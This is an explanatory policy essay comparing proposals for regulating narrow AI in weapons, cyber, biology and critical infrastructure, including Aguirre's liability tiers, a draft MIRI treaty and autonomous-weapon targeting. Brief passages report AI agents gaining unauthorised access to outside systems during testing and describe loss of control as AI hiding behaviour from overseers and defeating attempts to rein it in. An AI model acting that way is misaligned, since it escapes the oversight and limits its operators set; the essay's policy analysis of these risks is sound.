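# Weapons, cyber, biology and critical infrastructure in proposals to permit narrow AI

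## What is a safe harbor for narrow AI, and what would a domain carve-out change?

Developers build narrow AI for one task or a few related tasks, such as recognising images, playing chess or predicting protein shapes. General-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, handles a wide range of tasks, including many its developers never trained it for. Several researchers and campaign groups want governments to restrict or ban the most powerful general-purpose systems, especially those that can act on their own, and to regulate narrow systems more lightly. They expect narrow systems to deliver most of what people want from AI, with risks that ordinary institutions can manage.

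A safe harbor is a legal provision that gives lighter liability or regulation to anyone who meets stated conditions. A domain carve-out would exclude a whole field of use from that lighter treatment, so systems in that field would face stricter rules however narrow they are. Lighter treatment is harder to defend in a few fields, because a narrow system can aim a weapon, break into a computer network, design a virus or run a power grid, and one failure or misuse can kill many people or disable essential services.

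Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives a detailed version of the lighter treatment. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, though he wrote the essay in his own name. He wants governments to require companies to count the computation that goes into their models, and to cap it at 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. He estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the training cap. Below the caps, he would add a liability rule and tiered safety standards, both of which would treat narrow systems more lightly on the basis of the same three properties.

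### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

"AGI" usually stands for artificial general intelligence. Aguirre reads it as autonomy, generality and intelligence, three properties that a system can have separately. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* contain a test for each:

- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone can easily make it do so. Self-driving cars, robots and financial trading bots pass the test. GPT-4 and image classifiers do not.
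- Generality is strong if a system has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 passes, as does MuZero, a game-playing program from the laboratory DeepMind. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, does not, and neither do self-driving cars or image generators.
- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best; a general system has to do so across a broad range. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 pass. GPT-4 and Siri do not.

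The intelligence test measures a narrow system only on its speciality, so AlphaFold, which can only predict protein structures, scores as high as o3.

Aguirre's central claim is that the most acute risks come from systems that combine all three properties at a high level. Only humans have had that combination so far, and a machine that had it could replace people or resist them. He thinks a system that lacks any one of the three is a tool. In *Engineering the future*, the essay's ninth chapter, he cautions that a tool can still be dangerous, as a chainsaw is, though not in the way a pet tiger is. He adds that systems with two of the properties are riskier than systems with one and "will require major efforts to manage".

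### The liability rule and the tiers

Under the liability rule, anyone who creates or provides an advanced system strong in all three properties would be strictly liable for harm it causes, without proof of carelessness. Aguirre models this on the law on transporting explosives and other hazardous materials. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for the system would be liable for the harm, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

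Appendix C then lists the safe harbors. Liability reverts to the ordinary kind, which in the United States generally means fault-based liability, for a system that is

- small, in that its computation stays at least ten times below the caps;
- weak, roughly below human experts at its intended tasks;
- narrow, with a fixed and quite limited scope that its developers specifically designed and trained it for;
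- passive, with very little ability "even under modest modification" to act or perform complex multi-step tasks without direct human control; or
- demonstrably safe, through a proof or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

Meeting any one of these conditions is enough to qualify for a safe harbor, though a careless developer can still lose a lawsuit. To claim a safe harbor, the developer prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and an agency or an accredited auditor approves it. For the compute threshold, credible estimates of the computation are enough.

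Under the safety standards, regulators instead count how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree, and duties increase with that number.

| Tier | Systems covered | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | "Based on risk and use", potentially a safety case that national authorities approve |
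| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Safety case that bounds the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent safety audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees such a bound, plus specifications that include controllability, a permanent kill switch and robustness to malicious use |
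| RT-4 | Any model above the compute caps | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

The two-property permission exempts a system strong in at most two of the three properties from the strictest treatment, but it comes with conditions. A developer at RT-2 has to register before training, persuade national authorities in every country where people can use the model that the risk of major harm is acceptably low, and let outsiders attack the system to look for flaws, both with and without access to its inner workings. That is much more than most software companies have to do today. "Permitted" means only that the developer doesn't have to prove the system controllable to the RT-3 standard and that ordinary liability applies.

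A month before Aguirre's essay, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) set out the same tiers with stricter requirements at the lower levels. Every RT-1 system would need a safety audit by national authorities, whereas Aguirre would make this depend on "risk and use". At RT-2, the company would have to quantify the risk. The institute compares this to the rule for American nuclear plants, whose operators must show an annual meltdown risk below one in a million.

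The two mechanisms would also take effect at different times. Aguirre's eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, presents liability as the fast measure, which legislators can clarify before detailed standards exist. Later, compliance with regulation could become the safe harbor, and the safe harbors for weak, narrow and passive systems could become lighter regulatory regimes. Until then, a narrow system would be subject only to the liability rule and existing law in its field.

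### Six systems under both rules

The table classifies six systems: a self-driving car, a weapon that picks its own targets, a passive model that designs viruses, a program that hunts for security flaws on its own, a controller that runs part of a power grid, and a trading bot. Aguirre himself calls the car autonomous and narrow, and the trading bot autonomous. The other classifications are based on his definitions.

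| System | Strong in | Tier | Developer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Autonomy; intelligence if it drives as well as an expert | RT-2, otherwise RT-1 | Fault-based (narrow) |
| Weapon that picks its own targets | Autonomy; intelligence if it identifies targets as well as an expert | RT-2, otherwise RT-1 | Fault-based (narrow) |
| Passive virus-design model | Intelligence | RT-1 | Fault-based (narrow and passive) |
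| Vulnerability finder, purpose-built | Autonomy and intelligence | RT-2 | Fault-based (narrow) |
| Vulnerability finder, built on an expert-level general model | All three | RT-3 | Strict |
| Grid controller | Autonomy; intelligence if it matches expert operators | RT-2, otherwise RT-1 | Fault-based (narrow) |
| Trading bot | Autonomy; intelligence if it trades as well as an expert | RT-2, otherwise RT-1 | Fault-based (narrow) |

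The liability column hardly varies. A system that lacks any one of the properties qualifies for a safe harbor, and all the purpose-built systems lack generality, so the weapon gets the same terms as the trading bot. The tiers do separate the systems, but not by how much harm they could do. The virus-design model, which might contribute to an epidemic, is one tier below a competent self-driving car because the car operates on its own and the model needs a user.

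Less competent systems also face lighter requirements. A weapon that recognises targets worse than a trained soldier counts as weak, so it drops from RT-2 to RT-1, where a safety case is only a possibility, and it gains a second safe harbor from strict liability. The same applies to a grid controller that runs the network less well than human operators would. Lighter requirements make sense when the worry is that a system might turn on its makers, but in a weapon or a grid controller, poor performance is itself a reason to worry. A regulator could correct for this under the words "based on risk and use", but the tier doesn't require it.

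A safety case also has to show different things under the two mechanisms. At RT-2, the developer must show that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. For the safe harbor, as Aguirre summarises it, the developer must show that the system is weak, narrow or passive. A virus-design model is narrow, and an honest safety case could establish that without addressing what a hostile user might do with the model. The developer might not need a safety case at all. Aguirre notes that many of the most capable narrow systems are well within his limits on computation, and a model trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP could use the compute safe harbor if its running speed stayed ten times below the cap on speed. GPT-4 falls under that training figure.

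The vulnerability finder appears twice because its classification depends on how its developer built it. A program designed and trained only to find flaws in code is narrow. Many current hacking agents instead run on a general-purpose language model with tools attached. If that model performs at expert level across a broad range of tasks, the combined system has all three properties, however it is marketed. Appendix C makes it difficult for a developer to argue that the tools and instructions confine the system to one job, because it describes narrow AI as having a scope that its developers designed *and trained* it for.

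### What Aguirre writes about dangerous domains

Aguirre saw at least part of this problem. General capability triggers scrutiny in his scheme, but he writes in a footnote to his eighth chapter that it makes sense for especially risky uses to trigger more. He gives the example of an expert virology system, which "even if narrow and passive, should probably go in a higher tier". He adds that the former US executive order on AI had some of this structure for biological capabilities.

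This is a tentative domain carve-out. It does not specify which higher tier he means. RT-2 would require registration, a bound on major harm and independent audits, but only RT-3 requires robustness to malicious use, and malicious use is the main worry about a virology model. The footnote also changes only which tier of standards applies to the system. It does not close the safe harbors in Appendix C, so the developer of the virology system would still face fault-based liability.

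He says little about weapons. In the ninth chapter, he writes that anyone who puts AI into weaponry or command-and-control systems must be able to trust it and keep it secure, and he thinks today's AI is neither trustworthy nor secure. He does not turn this into a rule about tiers or liability. In the same chapter, he lists life-and-death decisions among the areas where automation may be inappropriate, and he would address those areas by applying and extending existing law.

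His demand for numerical guarantees is broader. The more autonomous a system is, the more he wants guarantees that limit what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe the number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures such as the mean time between failures. For software, he hopes for mathematical proofs, for example that a human can always shut a program down. If applied seriously, this demand would constrain the car, the weapon and the grid controller whether or not they are general. It would do little about the virus-design model, which takes no actions that a guarantee could limit.

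### Loss of control, misuse and accident

How serious the gaps are depends on the kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Such a system would have to hide its behaviour from overseers, plan and act by itself in complex environments, and defeat attempts to rein it in. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, but these requirements explain why someone worried about it would choose autonomy, generality and intelligence as the warning signs. A protein model cannot evade its overseers, and a grid controller that processes only voltages and loads has no obvious way to make long-term plans against its operators. Aguirre says that his provisions aim to prevent runaway intelligence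 and are far from all that governing AI will require.

Misuse and accidents do not require the same combination of capability, autonomy and generality in an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to do harm that the developer did not want, and the user supplies the autonomy and generality that the system lacks. For example, a person who wants a pathogen can choose the goal, order the materials and do the laboratory work, and may need the system only for the one step that would otherwise take a rare expert.

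A benign case gives some idea of what that step looks like. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes how the team behind Evo, a model for biological design, generated 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria but not humans. Sixteen were viable. The team was skilled and had to add fine-tuning, prompts and filters specific to that virus. The case is evidence that a design tool can produce working viruses, but weaker evidence about what an unskilled attacker could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records an open debate about whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or lets novices do what they could not do before. If novices are the main concern, a general chatbot that can coach them through each stage may be the greater danger, and the triad looks better. But the report also finds that technical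 safeguards on specialised biological and chemical tools tend to lag behind those on general-purpose systems, which counts against the triad.

The label "passive" is also less stable than it looks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that joining AI agents to biological tools may create capabilities that are not readily apparent when evaluators test either one alone. Aguirre's definitions partly account for this, since a system counts as autonomous if someone can easily make it so, and as passive only if it stays passive under modest modification. A regulator would have to decide whether connecting an agent to a design tool modestly modifies the tool or creates a new system with a different developer. On the second reading, the tool keeps its safe harbor.

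Accidents, which Shah and colleagues call "mistakes", require no bad intent from anyone. In their example, an AI agent running a power grid does not realise that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out, which causes an outage. The agent's autonomy matters here because nobody checks its decision in time, while its generality and intelligence matter only in that a more capable agent might have noticed the problem.

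Shah and colleagues also make the best case for not worrying much about this kind of harm. They argue that when no adversary is involved, standard safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk, as it has for human error. They expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or from systems that knowingly work against their developers. That supports leaving narrow autonomous systems to the engineers and inspectors who already oversee cars and power stations. But the precautions they recommend include avoiding deployment in situations with extreme stakes, which is already a rule about domains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that no combination of methods ensures the high reliability that critical domains require, though this finding concerns general-purpose systems. A controller with a fixed set of inputs and actions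 should be easier to test, an advantage of narrowness that the triad does capture.

Aguirre addresses misuse by discussing powerful tools that let many people do what once required hiring a team of chemists. He proposes strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public, comparable to those on details of nuclear and explosive technology. But these restrictions are separate from his liability rule, so a developer who sold access to the wrong customer without ever releasing the model openly would still be in the safe harbor.

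### Four ways to respond

A legislator who adopted the two-property permission would have four basic options for a high-consequence domain.

One option is to change nothing. The virus-design model stays at RT-1, the grid controller stays at RT-1 or RT-2, both developers face fault-based liability, and other law covers the remaining risks. Aguirre takes this approach to self-driving cars, which he says would remain under the significant regulation they already face. The approach is sensible wherever such regulation exists and works, which has to be checked field by field.

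Another is added oversight. The system keeps its safe harbor from strict liability, but because of the field, the developer or operator takes on extra duties that apply before anyone gets hurt. These may be a higher tier (as in the virology footnote), a licence, required human approval of certain decisions, or checks on who may use the system.

Excluding the domain from the safe harbor would instead make the developer of the virus-design model strictly liable, even though the model is narrow and passive. This changes who pays after a disaster, and therefore the incentives beforehand, but it does not by itself require any testing. A legislator could also exclude the domain only in part, by removing the safe harbors for small, weak, narrow and passive systems but keeping the one for systems whose developers can show negligible expected harm, so the safety case would have to address harm.

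The last option is a ban, which applies regardless of any safety case. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles that Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and some 900 others have signed, includes a ban on designing AI systems so that they can control weapons of mass destruction, with no exception for narrow systems. Aguirre's liability scheme includes a milder measure, the injunction, a court order that halts development of a system with a high risk of public harm.

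A government can combine the options. It might put virus-design models under RT-2 and also withdraw the safe harbor, or ban one type of weapon and license the others.

All of them except "no change" are carve-outs, which are easy to confuse with exemptions, partly because people use the word "carve-out" for both. A carve-out tightens the rules for a field by removing it from a permission, while an exemption loosens the rules for a user or a use by removing it from a restriction. An exemption might, for instance, keep a law on AI from applying to the armed forces, or let a vetted laboratory use a model that others may not. Aguirre counts the military exemption in the European Union's AI Act among that law's flaws. A statute could include both in the same field, by withdrawing the safe harbor from weapons that pick their own targets and also exempting anything built for national defence, which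 would free nearly every such weapon from the stricter rule.

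## What do published proposals say about weapons, cyber, biology and infrastructure?

Proposals to restrict advanced AI usually base their limits on the computation behind a system, its general capabilities or who can access it. Few include a separate rule for weapons, cyber, biology or critical infrastructure. The existing rules mostly concern biology and hacking. Autonomous weapons get much less attention, and one prominent strategy recommends that states adopt AI-enabled weapons.

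The most detailed text is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its fifteen articles are written for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The paper defines this as AI so far beyond human thinking that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

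### Limits on training computation

The treaty would mainly control training, the process that creates a model, and would sort training runs into three bands:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval and nobody monitors them.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer reports the run in advance, opens the training code and data to the coalition's technical body, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
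- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of models that predate the treaty, the limit is 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but they chose to limit training computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation as they would allow, though still much less than Aguirre's proposed cap.

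No article specifically restricts the use of AI in weapons, hacking, biology or infrastructure. The bands would still affect narrow systems in those fields, but not in proportion to the danger.

A small company could train a modest virus-design model on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without telling anyone. Those chips need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP. If the run went above that level, the treaty's technical body could pause it on seeing "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a phrase broad enough to cover pathogen design. The commentary also describes possible reviews of whether models are becoming dangerous in specific domains. But the formal purpose of those reviews is to decide whether the treaty's thresholds need revising, and the commentary's only example of a dangerous task is automating AI research.

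A weapon's targeting model would be much harder to get approved, though this is probably unintended. The limits apply to governments as well as companies, with no exception for the armed forces. If the US military wanted to train a targeting model with more than 10²² FLOP, it would have to show its training data to the coalition's staff and get written approval from an on-site Chinese inspector. China would likewise need an American inspector's approval. Neither military seems likely to accept this, so both would have a reason to keep their weapon models below 10²² FLOP, where nobody checks them.

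The proposal makes one concession to military secrecy. At data centres that matter for national security, the coalition could monitor chips with more automated methods and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The proposal suggests this would make the treaty easier to accept, but it includes no similar exception to the rule on approving training runs.

Hacking raises a different problem, because the treaty lets people keep running the models they already have. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, and they give this as a reason to stop early. It is already late to do that for hacking, as recent break-ins by AI agents show. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, a legal think tank's case for slowing AI down, lists several. OpenAI's agents got into a non-public Australian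 government portal, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four cases during testing, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies, also during testing. The treaty would prevent the owners of these general-purpose models from improving them with heavy further training, but the existing versions could still be used.

### Applications that the treaty would exempt

Two articles of Scher and colleagues' proposal aim to preserve useful narrow AI. Under Article IV, the technical body may grant exemptions, called "carveouts", for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General deems safe. A developer with an exemption could train above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or have its training between the two thresholds presumed approved. The United States and China could each veto an exemption.

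Article VIII restricts research on four subjects:

- better methods for training general-purpose systems;
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or evading the computation limits;
- advances in making AI chips; and
- better chip designs.

Under the article, research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The article also leaves industrial automation unrestricted, which would presumably cover power grid controllers.

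The condition concerns only general capabilities, so a model that makes viruses more transmissible would satisfy it, as would a program that picks targets for a drone. Read literally, the treaty encourages research on both. The authors almost certainly did not intend this, since every application they list is benign. They also model some of their procedures on the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, which already ban whole classes of weapons. But officials would have to apply the text as written, and some cases would be hard to decide.

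A company might use an AI model to design harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. This is medical technology, but someone else might be able to use the same model to design a pathogen. If the company asked for permission to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the Director-General would have to decide whether "safe" means unlikely to lead to superintelligence or unlikely to help someone commit murder. The treaty's definitions favour the first reading, because under them an activity is dangerous only if it substantially raises the risk of superintelligence. A short proviso excluding weapons, cyber, biology and critical infrastructure from the treaty's encouragement and exemptions would close this gap without weakening the halt.

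Some of the domains do appear in the appendices. One appendix sketches how governments might work up to the treaty in stages. In the first stage, the United States and China would declare that they will avoid AI for certain banned purposes, which the appendix does not specify, and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and election systems. The appendix presents this as building on a 2024 agreement between the two countries that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons.

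A pledge of this kind depends on the target, so it would cover a narrow attack program as much as a general one. However, it permits retaliation and does nothing about criminals, and the whole staged path is presented as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. A separate appendix on what governments could do today includes a suggestion to work with China on standards for testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

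In the treaty's articles, cyber operations are a way to gather intelligence and enforce the treaty. As a last resort, a member state could sabotage another country's attempt to build superintelligence, but it would have to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical".

### Capabilities that no system may have

Computation thresholds miss small models, so some campaigners also propose bans that apply to models of any size. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from ControlAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, proposes both. A national regulator would license any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold GPT-4 would have exceeded, and any data centre that performs more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, but approval would be automatic unless they significantly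 upgraded the model's capabilities.

Below those thresholds, the regulator could still act against four kinds of system:

- AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks;
- "unbounded" AI, for which no safety case shows that it will not use the capabilities of concern;
- AI that can escape its designated environment, or reach external systems to an extent that the regulator considers unsafe by design, even with authorisation; and
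- AI that improves or develops other AI systems.

A developer who broke these rules could lose its licences, have its systems deleted by the regulator, and face criminal prosecution. Similar prohibitions are central to *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's longer plan, whose first phase aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

The brief contains no rule about weapons, biology or infrastructure. The ban on reaching external systems comes closest, because an autonomous hacking program breaks into other people's computers. The ban would apply however narrow the program was, even if the target's owner consented. A security company that runs such a program against its clients' networks would therefore depend on the regulator's view of what scope is safe. But the ban would not cover a passive program that reads code, finds a flaw and reports it to a human attacker.

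The rule on unbounded systems could be much wider, because taken at face value it requires a safety case for every AI system. That is more than Aguirre asks of systems strong in one property. Yet a virus-design model could pass, because the developer has to show that the AI will not use certain capabilities, while the worry with such a model is the person using it. A weapon that picks its own targets could also pass if its maker showed that it stays within its designated task and area.

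ControlAI's brief would let the regulator oversee applications that present catastrophic or extinction-level risks, and a safety board would define which capabilities require licensing. The board could add pathogen design to its list without new legislation, but the brief wouldn't require it to.

### Dangerous data and high-risk uses

The Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposes that the US Congress prohibit training AI models on the most dangerous "dual-use research of concern", meaning life sciences research that others could readily misuse to do serious harm. It also proposes restricting the use of such research to train narrow AI systems in particular, which makes the proposal a full domain carve-out.

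The restriction applies to a model's training data rather than its properties, so a virus-design model isn't exempt for being passive or small. Unlike a liability rule, it takes effect before anyone has trained the dangerous system. However, a regulator would have to know what went into the training data. A model might also learn much of what an attacker needs from ordinary genetic sequences that nobody classes as research of concern, and the restriction would then miss it.

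The roadmap has a second rule that could apply to narrow biological models. Developers would have to submit the most powerful AI systems, and any others that could pose CBRN threats, for testing in an "AIxBio sandbox", a controlled test environment that a draft of the 2025 US defence bill proposed. So even a small specialised model would need testing if it could help to make a weapon.

For other narrow systems, the institute proposed that AI built for one domain should meet the legal standards of that domain. A grid controller would follow electricity regulation, and a targeting system would follow the law on weapons. Few of these proposals explicitly leave matters to other law in this way. The approach works only where that law exists and covers what the AI does. The institute may have added extra rules on biology because it saw a gap there, but it leaves open whether similar gaps exist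 elsewhere.

*AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which the Future of Life Institute wrote with the youth organisation Encode Justice, supports a federal licensing system like the one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed. Licensing would cover both general-purpose AI and "high-risk use cases of narrow AI", with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. This added oversight could extend to weapons, cyber, biology and infrastructure if legislators defined "high-risk" to include them. The proposal fits awkwardly with the institute's 2025 tiers, which depend on how many of certain properties a system has rather than on how it is used.

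### Restricting terrorists and arming states

A different approach is to ask who will use a system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep AI that can help build weapons of mass destruction away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose three kinds of control:

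- governments track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling;
- developers and governments protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft; and
- AI companies detect and block malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

They decide which technologies to control by asking whether each one favours attackers or defenders. They think technologies that favour defenders should spread widely, and that governments should limit those that favour attackers and could cause harm that grows to a catastrophe. They consider it debatable whether to limit technologies that favour attackers but do only local harm.

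One published proposal places biology and attacks on infrastructure among the things governments should limit. An engineered pathogen spreads by itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Operators of power and water systems often can't install security patches promptly, because the systems have to run without interruption or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. In one of the proposal's scenarios, a hacker makes digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, and the surges burn out transformers that take years to replace.

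The test does not depend on whether the technology is general. A narrow virus-design model fails it for the same reasons as a chatbot that can teach virology, so the test is a better guide to misuse than a count of the three properties. It is less useful for accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the grid as something attackers might break, but a grid controller that fails without any attacker does not favour attack or defence.

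For states, their advice is the opposite. They consider AI-enabled weapons, and the careful integration of AI into command and control, increasingly essential for military strength, though they list meaningful human control over command systems as a continuing problem that better engineering alone will not solve. This advice is in tension with their warning that armed forces could come to depend so heavily on automation that people lose control of it, through a series of small decisions that each look sensible at the time. No single system in that scenario has to be autonomous, general and highly intelligent. A large collection of narrow systems might be enough, in which case the two-property permission would allow the whole process.

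Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development. Militaries want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, such as hacking and autonomous operation, so no major power would trust the others to stop. They think a treaty would fail without verification or the threat of force. Scher and colleagues answer part of this objection, since their proposed treaty includes both inspections and provisions for using force. It would also keep narrow weapon models below the computation limits legal, so armies would give up much less than under a ban on military AI, which may make agreement easier. Scher and colleagues write that the strategic interests of the United States and China must be accommodated, but they do not give this as their reason for leaving weapons out.

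### Reasons for the missing rules

The lack of rules on cyber and biology in the MIRI text does not mean that Scher and colleagues consider narrow AI safe in those domains. They name large-scale cyberattacks and new biological weapons among risks that could lead to unprecedented catastrophes. They set these risks aside because they think humanity would probably survive them but would not survive a hostile superintelligence. They also suggest strong controls on misuse as one possible condition for eventually lifting the halt, which implies that such controls do not exist yet.

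They add that a halt would itself reduce the misuse of powerful AI. This is plausible for future general-purpose models, which nobody would be able to train, but much less convincing for a small virus-design model that the treaty does not restrict.

ControlAI gives no reason for omitting these domains. The simplest explanation is that they fall outside the subject of its brief, which is extinction and loss of control, and the omission is poor evidence for anything else.

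Research agendas have similar omissions. More than a hundred participants from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They considered only general-purpose AI, which excluded narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They still set separate priorities for cyber misuse and for biological and chemical security, including faster patching of critical infrastructure and better screening of DNA orders. They also called for simulations to test whether general-purpose vision models could let many people misuse autonomous drones. A vision model trained only to guide drones would be outside that agenda, although it could do the same damage.

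The table compares the proposals by domain. "No specific rule" means that only the general limits on computation, capability or research apply.

| Proposal | Weapons | Cyber | Biology | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, treaty articles | No specific rule | No specific rule; cyber sabotage available for enforcement | No specific rule; drug discovery encouraged | No specific rule; industrial automation unrestricted |
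| Scher and colleagues, appendices | Unspecified banned purposes; builds on the 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons | No first use of AI-driven attacks on infrastructure | Shared standards for testing CBRN risks | Protected as a target by the no-first-use pledge |
| ControlAI, policy brief | No specific rule | Ban on access to external systems that the regulator deems unsafe | No specific rule | No specific rule |
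| Future of Life Institute, Senate roadmap | Domain-specific AI follows the law of its field | Domain-specific AI follows the law of its field | Limits on training data, including for narrow AI; sandbox tests for CBRN threats | Domain-specific AI follows the law of its field |
| Future of Life Institute, licensing statement | Licence if the use counts as high-risk | Licence if the use counts as high-risk | Licence if the use counts as high-risk | Licence if the use counts as high-risk |
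| Hendrycks and colleagues | States should adopt AI-enabled weapons and keep meaningful human control of command | Keep attack capabilities from rogue actors | Keep weapon-design capabilities from rogue actors | Protect as a target |

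## Should weapons that choose their own targets be permitted because they are narrow?

Weapons that choose their own targets are a hard case for the two-property permission. The permission covers them because they are narrow, yet a drone trained to recognise tanks can attack the wrong people, and an army can launch thousands of such drones without anyone choosing the victims. Narrowness helps engineers to test such a weapon, but it does little to answer the other objections, and it makes it harder for the weapon to tell civilians from fighters.

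### From activation to attack

To attack with a lethal autonomous weapon, a person first gives it a target profile, an area to search and usually a time limit. The profile is a set of sensor readings that represent a type of target, such as the radar signal of an air-defence battery, the outline and heat of a tank, or the shape of a human body. After launch, the weapon moves through the area and scans for objects that might match. Its software scores each candidate. If the score passes a threshold that the designers or users set beforehand, the weapon attacks, often by diving into the target and exploding.

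The person who launches a weapon that chooses its own targets may find out what it hit only afterwards. Much of the debate relies on a description of such weapons in which the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)" or exactly when and where the force will land. Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons law, endorses that description in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024).

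The pilot of an ordinary armed drone watches a video feed, picks a vehicle or a person and gives the order to strike. Some drones add terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the last stretch of the flight. A ship's defensive gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, is closer to an autonomous weapon. Once the crew switches it to automatic, its radar finds incoming missiles and the gun fires without an order for each shot.

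| Weapon | What a person chooses | What software chooses | Usual targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Each target and the moment of attack | Little beyond keeping the aircraft steady | Whatever the pilot sees |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Each target | The final flight path | Whatever the pilot sees |
| Ship's defensive gun | When to switch to automatic | Which incoming object to shoot, and when | Missiles and aircraft |
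| Drone that searches for targets | Area, time limit and target profile | Which object to attack, when and where | Radars, vehicles, possibly people |

Aguirre's three properties do not distinguish the gun from the searching drone, since both are autonomous and narrow and may be better than a person at their one task. People treat them differently because the gun sits on a ship, shoots mainly at missiles and has a crew beside it who can turn it off.

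A landmine is a cruder example of the same point. It isn't AI, but Aguirre's tests would put it under the lightest rules. Most of the world's governments have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because a child can set one off as easily as a soldier can.

### Telling fighters from civilians

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. Supporters of autonomous weapons think software could help attackers meet all three requirements. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate claimed that such weapons have large advantages and can significantly reduce the harmful effects of their use, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

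The delegate offered no evidence, but there is a reasonable case for the claim. A machine doesn't panic or shoot first to save its own life. It can break off an attack in the last second, and a small warhead that hits one tank does less damage than a barrage of shells around it. If the alternative is to shell the edge of a village, a drone may well kill fewer people.

The share of a weapon's attacks that hit civilians depends on what else is in the search area. Suppose a classifier recognises 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. In an area with 20 military and 980 civilian trucks, it would flag 19 military trucks and about 20 civilian ones, so about half its attacks would hit civilians. On a stretch of front that all civilians have left, the same software would hit none. A stricter threshold would spare more civilian trucks but miss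 more military ones. An accuracy figure from a test range is therefore of little use until someone specifies where the army will send the weapon.

The figure may also not apply in a new place. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that targeting models can get much worse outside the conditions they were trained and tested in. They give the example of a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. Even a model with varied training data may do badly in the tropics if its developers tested and tuned it only in temperate Europe. War also keeps producing new conditions that nobody has tested. People may not notice when a model fails, because it is hard to see what a neural network bases its decisions on.

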